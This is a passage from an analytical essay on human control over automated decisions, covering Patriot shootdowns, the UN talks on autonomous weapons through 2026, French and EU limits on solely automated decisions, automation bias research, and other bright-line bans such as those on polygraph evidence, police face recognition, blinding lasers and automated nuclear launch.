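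Patriot played a much greater role in two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait killed two British airmen who were returning to base in a Tornado. The software had classified their plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A soldier approved the launch, but British investigators found that the criteria for that type of missile were too broad and that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the plane turned.

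On 2 April, a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy fighter as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers had told a crew to make the launchers ready as a precaution, thinking they could still decide whether to fire. They didn't realise that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights during the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a threat, while Iraq fired few missiles. For the same reason, most face matches are wrong when few people in a crowd are on the watchlist.

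Automation contributed least to the shootdown near Tehran on 8 January 2020, when an Iranian crew hit a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. Iran had just attacked American bases in Iraq and expected retaliation. By Iran's account, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees and a plane leaving the city seemed to be approaching. The operator couldn't reach his commanders and fired without their permission. Bode and Watts also include Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 among their cases. A Russian-made missile destroyed it over Ukraine in 2014, and little is publicly known about what that crew saw.

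Only the second Patriot incident involved a launch that nobody had quite ordered. The others, except perhaps Flight 17, fit Bode and Watts's claim in a different way, because the operators had full authority to fire but lacked the information or time to use it well. That is a serious problem, but these cases can't show that control declined over the decades, since the Iranian operator in 2020 had more say over the launch than the Patriot crew in April 2003. The researchers also chose systems that had failed, so the cases don't show how often automation prevented a mistake or stopped a missile that a slower crew would have missed.

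### Norms that nobody debated

The study builds on a theory that Bode and Huelss had set out three years earlier in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). They argue that norms, or shared standards of appropriate behaviour, form in practice as well as through open debate. This happens while armed forces develop, test and use weapons, and nobody has to state the norms. Scholars of international relations usually describe norms as the result of debate, in which campaigners make a case, governments argue about it, and most eventually accept a rule, often in a treaty.

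One theory separates fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works. Whether a machine may decide to kill is a fundamental question, while how many seconds an operator should have to cancel a launch is a procedural one, which engineers and trainers settle because they have to. The danger, on this theory, is that the procedural answer gradually settles the fundamental question too. If crews everywhere supervise automatic launches with a few seconds to object, governments may come to regard that as what human control means.

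This resembles Volokh's is-ought heuristic, with a routine in place of a law, and is close to what Vaughan found at NASA. Armed forces changed some operating practices after the 2003 incidents, as Bode and Watts acknowledge, but didn't reconsider whether to keep adding automation.

That reaction is the best evidence for an unspoken norm, but commanders may have kept the automation because missiles had become faster and more numerous and nobody had a better way to stop them. To show that practice changed the standard, one would want to find diplomats who accepted a weaker idea of control because of air defences, or who at least borrowed the terms used to describe those systems.

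### A directive written around existing weapons

Some of those terms come from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 as the first national policy on autonomous weapons. The directive generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Commanders must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

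The directive exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they do not select humans as targets. Officials wrote the new procedure so that Phalanx and Patriot would not have to go through it. The 2023 version kept this exemption and added a similar one for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This was a small extension, but the original argument had rested partly on saving the lives of people aboard, which does not apply to uncrewed craft.

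"Semi-autonomous" weapons, a second category, are also exempt from most of the procedure. They may do nearly everything themselves as long as they attack only "specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator". Bode and Huelss report that critics called this a distinction without a difference, because the directive barely defines what selecting a target means.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless welcomed the directive, calling it the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons partly because it would expire after ten years. The physicist Mark Gubrud replied that such expiry dates were routine and that officials could waive the restrictions. He was right that the directive regulated these weapons but did not forbid them.

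### How existing weapons entered the talks

The UN negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016.

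Several governments tried to define autonomous weapons in ways that kept existing systems out of the discussion. France argued in 2016 that automatic systems already in service were not lethal autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons of the future. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon of the time could do that, so none of Britain's air defences counted as autonomous, however much they did without human control. Bode and Huelss remark that this arguably excluded the near-term problem by definition.

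Other states defended the existing systems openly. Russia argued in 2019 that states should not single out highly automated weapons for restrictions, because automation helped these weapons hit the right targets. In a 2018 paper, the United States drew on existing practice to argue that automated targeting could reduce harm to civilians. Unlike the British definition, this was an appeal to precedent, with the older machines as proof that people can manage autonomy.

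The disagreement was still unresolved in 2025. That year, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by Ambassador in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, listed the inclusion or exclusion of "existing (defensive) systems" among the controversial points. The group's draft that December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", which is very close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition. The draft also left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

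At the group's last session, in September 2026, delegates argued over whether the description should leave out weapons aimed at a "specific group of targets" that people had picked, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called the proposed exception a loophole. The longer a weapon searches and the farther it travels, the less an operator's original judgment about those targets is worth. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each one.

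The exception survived. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing hours, the chair explained that it covers a group that people have identified themselves, such as a particular military formation, but not a whole class of objects from which the weapon itself chooses. The wording strongly resembles the Pentagon's "specific target groups", though the resemblance alone doesn't prove that anyone copied it.

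The states that wanted to leave existing weapons out seem to have lost on the main point. The chair recorded that the description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but not adopted them. Under such a proposal, a government could have argued that a gun built to stop missiles was defensive and so didn't count. The agreed text appears to cover Phalanx in automatic mode, because the gun then chooses its own targets from a class.

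Governments gave up little by accepting this description, however, because the text doesn't ban the weapons it describes. Turkey agreed to the report on the understanding that human control does not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the text as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection. Crews supervise Phalanx in much this way. Russia said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

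Bode and Huelss's theory predicts these positions. But the positions are weak evidence that practice with air defence systems caused them, because a government that wants freedom to build new weapons would favour a loose standard of control even if it had never owned one.

### Shooting at missiles and shooting at people

Defenders of air defences can fairly object that stopping missiles is a narrow case. The target is an object, the weapon protects a small area for a short time, and a crew who waited to deliberate might die. As with airbags, the argument for automation is that a person may be too slow. That argument doesn't carry over to a drone that searches a town for soldiers, because its operators often have time to look, and people can surrender or turn out to be civilians.

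Many supporters of a treaty accept this distinction. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and regulating the rest. Under the expert group's December 2025 draft, states would have limited the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and used the weapons only against military objects. Air defences already mostly work within limits like these, so they may have given the negotiators a model for restricting autonomous weapons as well as an argument for permitting them.

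The line between objects and people is harder to keep in practice, since radar shows tracks, not the people aboard. Patriot's software classified the Tornado and its crew as a missile. Automation has also moved from defence to attack. Israel's Harop is a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its manufacturer says it can search for, identify and destroy targets autonomously. Bode and Huelss cite media reports that Azerbaijan used one in a deadly attack on a bus in 2016, though such reports rarely establish whether a weapon was operating autonomously.

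But Harop has obvious military uses, so nobody had to cite Phalanx to build it. In Ukraine, both sides have turned to drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Jamming is enough to explain that step without a precedent. The Pentagon's exemption for air defences did not authorise such weapons either. An American weapon that selects people as targets by itself still has to go through the senior review, so approving it would take a separate decision.

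### The 2026 review conference

The report that governments accepted in September was weaker than its drafts. The chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept treaty language such as "shall", while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

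The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Reuters reported that day that the United States and Russia were set to resist negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

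*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks in detail from the side of the treaty's supporters. During Friday night, the proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words too, and by half past three they were gone. The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

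Work on drafting a document of rules for autonomous weapons will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Air defences seem to have had little to do with this outcome. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons had large advantages. Neither argument depends on Phalanx as a precedent, and the consensus rule let Russia prevail without persuading anybody. The older weapons had more influence on the debate's vocabulary, through a Pentagon directive that was carefully written not to affect them.

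Løvold expects governments that want a treaty to pursue it outside the convention, where no single state could block it. The major military powers could then decline to join. Meanwhile, their crews and engineers will keep deciding how long an operator has to object, and by 2028 the experts may be describing a practice that has already changed.

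## Did the legal ban on purely automated decisions hold?

France has had a binding limit on automated judgment in its courts since 1978, while diplomats are still arguing over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. The European Union later adopted a broader but weaker rule covering important decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and benefits. Both rules reflect an idea that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum defended in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), that people should keep some judgments for themselves even if computers could make them.

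### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing people's statements as questions. He was appalled that people confided in it even though it understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. But he thought that intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer would learn from different experiences than a person does. He also feared that a computer therapist would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, as he wrote that many surgeons come to see people after years of cutting and sewing them.

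The book also argues, more cautiously, that nobody should yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise. Building a wise computer would answer that argument but not the fear about patients, which applies even to a machine that does the job well.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". McCarthy stood by it in a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book*, as long as "tell" could mean "eventually tell". He agreed that computers shouldn't do what nobody should do, but he saw nothing wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what the patient lost.

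McCarthy had a point, since Weizenbaum offered no evidence that such programs changed how patients saw themselves. Sarasin (2022) reread the book and found it sweeping and contradictory. But Weizenbaum's position is easier to defend for courts than for therapy. A patient mainly wants to get better, while a defendant also has a claim to a hearing before somebody who must answer for the decision, and making the machine more accurate doesn't satisfy that claim.

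### The French rule for judges

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed Safari, a government plan to link official files on French citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Under the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that involved assessing someone's conduct could not have as its basis ("fondement") automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The limit was looser for officials and companies, whose decisions could not have such processing as their *sole* basis ("seul fondement").

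A French employer could therefore turn down an applicant after considering both a computer profile and an interview. A judge who relied on a profile alongside other evidence would apparently have broken the law. This restriction on judges is stricter than the American rule in *Loomis*, which lets judges consider a risk score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. The French law also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

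Parliament has rewritten the law several times since then without adding the word "sole" to the rule for judges. Senator Joissains (2018) proposed a wider ban on basing any court decision on profiling in *Amendement N° COM-60*. A month later, Forteza (2018) used wording close to the original in *Amendement N° CL104*, and the law has kept that version, which is now Article 47.

According to *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), a ministerial reply of December 2019 called this article the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice. The reply also gave a practical reason for caution, which was that a prediction tool's error rate had never fallen below 20%. Like Weizenbaum's point about wisdom, that reason will weaken as software improves, but the ban applies however accurate the software becomes.

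The ban covers only assessments of conduct that draw on an automated evaluation of personality. In 2020 the government authorised DataJust, an algorithm to help estimate compensation for injuries, and France's highest administrative court upheld it. The justice ministry abandoned the project in 2022 for practical reasons. The ban's long survival may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because French courts had no tradition like Illinois's parole tables, and the law may have forbidden something that few French judges wanted to do.

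### From Article 15 to Article 22

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 followed the looser French rule. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for instance, their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The European Commission had worried that decision-makers would defer to a computer's seemingly objective answer and abdicate responsibility. But the article did not apply if a person took a real part in the decision, even if that person deferred heavily to the computer.

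Article 15 also had two exceptions. A company could automate decisions about a contract if it granted the customer's request or offered safeguards, such as a chance for the customer to object. A national law could authorise automated decisions if it protected people's interests. Article 15 applied in many more countries than the French law but forbade less, because it lacked the French law's stricter rule for judges. France adopted a version of the contract exception in 2004.

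In May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced Article 15 and made the rule stronger overall. It covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the software evaluates someone's personality. The contract exception now applies only if automation is necessary for the contract, and people who fall under it can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Regulators can also fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. But Article 22 added an exception for explicit consent, which somebody who badly needs a loan will usually give.

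At the same time, France loosened its own ban on purely automated decisions by officials, which had stood since 1978. Under a law of June 2018, a public body may take many individual decisions by algorithm alone if it tells the person it has done so, can explain the result in detail and does not use sensitive data. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted this but barred officials from relying solely on an algorithm that can rewrite its own rules without their control.

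France's data protection authority had used that ban only months before, in September 2017, when it ordered the government to stop allocating university places by algorithm alone. For oversubscribed courses, the software had ranked applicants by criteria such as where they lived, then drawn lots among those still tied. Under the replacement, Parcoursup, university committees rank the applicants. Some committees first sort the candidates with software, so although humans now formally make the decision, they may not always do so in practice.

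### How SCHUFA narrowed the gap

A company can try to avoid a ban on *solely* automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. European regulators warned in 2017 that token approval would not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Judges have sometimes enforced this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud.

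Another way around the ban was to divide the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank received a poor score and refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The bank had never seen the formula, so it could not have explained it.

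The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had said a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never object. De Cooman lists this question among four disputes that the case bears on. Another is whether human control must be effective or can be nominal.

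This approach considers what a score does in practice, but it leaves much open to argument because the judges did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for it to count as the decision. For example, it is unclear whether the score counts as the decision if bank staff read every applicant's payslips and still refuse 60% of low scorers. Even a bank that falls under Article 22 can keep scoring people if it meets one of the exceptions.

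In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about such scores. An Austrian had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result, for example that the applicant would have passed after two years at one address.

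Under the 2025 ruling, companies can no longer withhold information just by invoking trade secrets. They have to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had let SCHUFA keep its formula secret. The French law of 1978 promised people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated decisions, and the 2025 ruling gives people across the EU much of that right.

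### Britain reverses the default

After leaving the EU, Britain kept Article 22, which banned purely automated significant decisions with some exceptions, but then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies and public bodies may now fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

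The same Act, however, tightened the definition of a solely automated decision to one with no "meaningful human involvement", so having an employee approve everything unread makes no legal difference. British organisations also have less reason to pretend that somebody reviews their decisions, because they can openly automate them. This mainly disadvantages people who don't realise they could ask for a human, or don't have the time to.

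### The EU's unfinished amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change of emphasis in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. Article 22 would have listed the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and companies would have been allowed to automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it.

The Commission was trying to solve a real problem with the word "necessary" in the contract exception. A bank can nearly always hire someone to read loan applications, so if "necessary" means that no person could do the job, the exception covers almost nothing. But the word excludes very little if it doesn't matter whether a person could do the job. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the proposal would relax what is now a general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned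 that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

National governments resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. The Council of the EU's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it keeps the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, or explanatory passage. Recitals can influence how judges read a law even though they are not binding, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains.

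EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). A draft by two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the two sides agree on a text.

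### Do reviewers really review?

These rules protect people only if the person who reviews a machine's answer is able and willing to reject it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97%. When the instruments showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65% of the time. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

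Professional training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

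Officials have sometimes approved nearly every automated decision. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons for leaving it alone included lack of time and fear of trouble with their superiors. The questionnaire might usually have been right, so the low figure doesn't prove that the review was nominal. But if the questionnaire put even 5% of people in the wrong group, the clerks corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes. Poland dropped the system in 2019.

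Human review doesn't reliably remove discrimination either. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a more favourable result in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. People may therefore defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. But the civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

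Human review can work when people have other information and the freedom to use it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Unlike a clerk with only a questionnaire result, they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

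Better design helps too. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. They also liked these designs least, and the designs might not suit an employer who bought the software to save time. The legal scholar Ben Green, who examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, proposed requiring agencies to show that the oversight works before they rely on it.

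*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) objects that research of this kind concentrates on the reviewer and neglects the person the decision affects. That person may be the best placed to review it. A rejected borrower who learns that the score was based on an old debt knows whether the debt was paid, so the 2025 ruling on explanations may correct more mistakes than having another bank employee approve the decision.

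### The core that survived

The ban held best in its narrowest form. French judges still may not base an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated personality profile, and Parliament has made no exception for contracts, consent or human approval. For most other decisions in the EU, a company or public body still needs a legal ground to decide without human involvement, and usually has to offer some way to challenge the result. Britain has largely kept the right to challenge but has mostly dropped the requirement for a special legal ground.

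Many ordinary uses escaped the ban. Lenders and online businesses can use the exceptions for contracts and consent, and governments can pass laws that authorise automated decisions about taxes or benefits. The largest group escapes because a person formally decides, as when a police officer stops somebody after a face match. After *SCHUFA*, a judge can find that the ban applies anyway, but only by establishing how much the person relied on the machine. The French rule for judges avoids that difficulty because it forbids basing the decision on the profile, even if a person also considered the case.

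## Which other bright lines have held, and why?

American courts have mostly refused to admit lie detector evidence since 1923, while New Orleans gave up much of its ban on police face recognition after nineteen months. These bans, like others on weapons and military software, differ in who wanted to break them and how easily anyone could detect a violation.

### Lie detectors in court and at work

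James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear from William Marston, a psychologist who believed a person's blood pressure rises during a lie. Marston had tested Frye and thought he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused to admit the result. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court agreed, because scientific evidence had to rest on a method generally accepted in its field, and Marston's wasn't. The modern polygraph also records breathing and sweating, but judges applied the *Frye* ruling to it too.

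A similar test had helped get fingerprint evidence admitted in court in Illinois twelve years earlier. Courts may have treated the two differently partly because jurors can weigh a fingerprint as evidence, while a lie detector takes over their job of deciding whom to believe.

The Supreme Court considered this argument in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who helped Air Force investigators with drug cases, passed a polygraph test in which he denied taking drugs, but his urine contained methamphetamine. A military rule barred all polygraph evidence, so his court-martial never heard about the test. The justices upheld the rule by eight votes to one because experts did not agree that polygraphs were reliable. Only four endorsed the further argument that judging honesty belongs to the jury. Four others doubted that a total ban was wise and noted that the government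 itself relied on polygraphs for vital security decisions.

The bright line against polygraph evidence in court has some exceptions. New Mexico admits it under certain conditions, and some other states allow it if both sides agree beforehand. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with a more flexible one, and a few appeals courts then dropped their blanket bans. Judges still usually exclude the results.

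Congress drew a second line in 1988, when private employers were giving an estimated two million lie detector tests a year. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act stopped most of them from testing job applicants or staff. Employers may still ask for a test when they reasonably suspect an employee of involvement in a theft or similar loss, and some security and drug companies have wider exemptions. The Act has lasted 38 years, even though Congress passed it after the practice had become common. Applicants know when they are wired to a machine, and they can complain to the Labor Department or sue. Employers also had an easy substitute, because the law doesn't cover written honesty tests.

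Congress exempted government agencies, which went on using polygraphs to vet their own staff. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated how such screening might work on a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A more lenient test would flag only about 40 loyal employees but miss 8 of the 10 spies. With either test, most of those flagged would be innocent, as in a face search of a crowd with few wanted people in it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

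Probation officers also use polygraphs, for example on people in England and Wales who have left prison after serious sexual offences. Prosecutors can't use the results against them in a criminal trial, but an admission during a test can send them back to prison. Supporters say the tests prompt useful admissions, which may be true even if the machine can't detect lies. The polygraph therefore remained in use where the people being tested had the least power to refuse.

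### City bans on face recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, by a vote of eight to one. The city's police were not using it at the time, so they gave up little. The ban also covered information that officers obtained from face searches run by others.

Some officers got around the bans on face recognition by asking other agencies to run searches. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which adopted a ban in 2020, officers had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of searches that some police forces run, so the bans probably reduced the use of face recognition. But officers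 could break the bans by emailing another agency, and the public found out only because reporters obtained the records.

New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a surge in murders, the city council voted to let police use it to search for suspects in violent crimes, with trained examiners checking the results. Officers then went beyond the new rule. From 2023 they received live alerts on their phones from a private network of more than 200 cameras, and the alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, according to another *Washington Post* investigation. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the newspaper published its findings.

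Virginia reversed itself even faster. From July 2021 its local police could not use face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later a new law let them use it to search for suspects and missing people, but not to track people in public in real time. The software had to have scored at least 98% accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests. California barred face recognition on police body cameras for three years from 2020, and legislators did not renew the ban.

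These reversals show how little protection a ban gives when the council or legislature that passed it can repeal it by an ordinary vote. A police department can ask for the tool again after every shocking crime, while most of the people the ban protects never learn that it protected them. The reversals aren't evidence that people had come to accept face recognition through familiarity, because New Orleans changed course when violent crime rose, and Virginia replaced its ban with conditions that answered one of the main objections, unequal accuracy.

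### The European ban on live use

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban without exceptions, but national governments wanted several, and the final law has three. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

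Each exception needs a national law to permit it. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights and get prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start first and request approval within 24 hours. This is much stricter than London's policy, under which a senior officer's approval is enough. But even a search for a missing child requires cameras, software and trained staff. Once a force has them, Volokh's cost-lowering slope applies, because widening the list of crimes would need no new equipment.

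The Act treats retrospective search as high-risk but doesn't ban it. Live and retrospective search can be only minutes apart, so the definition of live use includes short delays. This is meant to stop police from avoiding the ban on live use by recording a crowd and searching the footage moments later.

An early test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest's Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far less serious than those on the Act's list. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Hungarian system counted as live, because police would send still images to a state institute for matching. Tens of thousands of people marched that June anyway. The case suggests that a government determined to use face search will probably argue that its system falls outside the legal definition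 before it openly breaks the ban.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, under the same convention that they later used for talks on autonomous weapons. The protocol bars armies from using these weapons and states from transferring them to anyone. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. It still permits devices that dazzle people temporarily, as well as lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or damage an enemy's sensors, even if those lasers sometimes blind a soldier by accident.

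Blinding laser weapons were close to deployment when states banned them. A Chinese company was offering a portable laser for sale in 1995, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled the American programme just as the negotiations were ending. No army yet depended on such a weapon, so nobody had to retire a working system or retrain the people who used it.

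Laser weapons were an exception to the Collingridge dilemma because nobody had to wait for a war to learn what harm they would do. Eye doctors already understood what a strong beam does to the retina, and the Red Cross had been bringing them together with military experts since 1989. The harm from an autonomous weapon is harder to establish in advance because it depends on the software and on where commanders use it.

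Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban, because a soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy. Generals also had reason to fear that people would aim cheap lasers at pilots. The ban has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. Smaller breaches would be hard to prove. In 1997 a Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship off the coast of Washington State. Investigators thought a laser might have caused the injuries, but a search of the ship found no laser.

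### Who may launch a nuclear weapon?

Nuclear powers have a stronger shared interest in restraint, since a false alarm could destroy them all. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

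When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

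The statement is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still analyse the warnings and rank the responses. A president with a few minutes to choose might have little basis for doubting the software, in which case human review would be nominal.

Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985, shows how hard it is to define human control. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would launch a nuclear strike by itself. Former Soviet officers describe it differently. They say leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as tremors, flashes and radiation, and check whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command,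 authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets to broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered leaving these officers out but decided against it.

On this account, leaders would decide whether to switch the system on, and officers in the bunker would then decide whether to launch. But the officers would have had little information beyond what the system gave them, and perhaps no way to reach anybody who knew more. Advocates of human control should also take Perimeter's purpose seriously. A leader who knew that the country could retaliate even after a successful first strike had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so delegating retaliation could give leaders more time to judge whether an attack was real. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia was not a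 party to the Lima statement.

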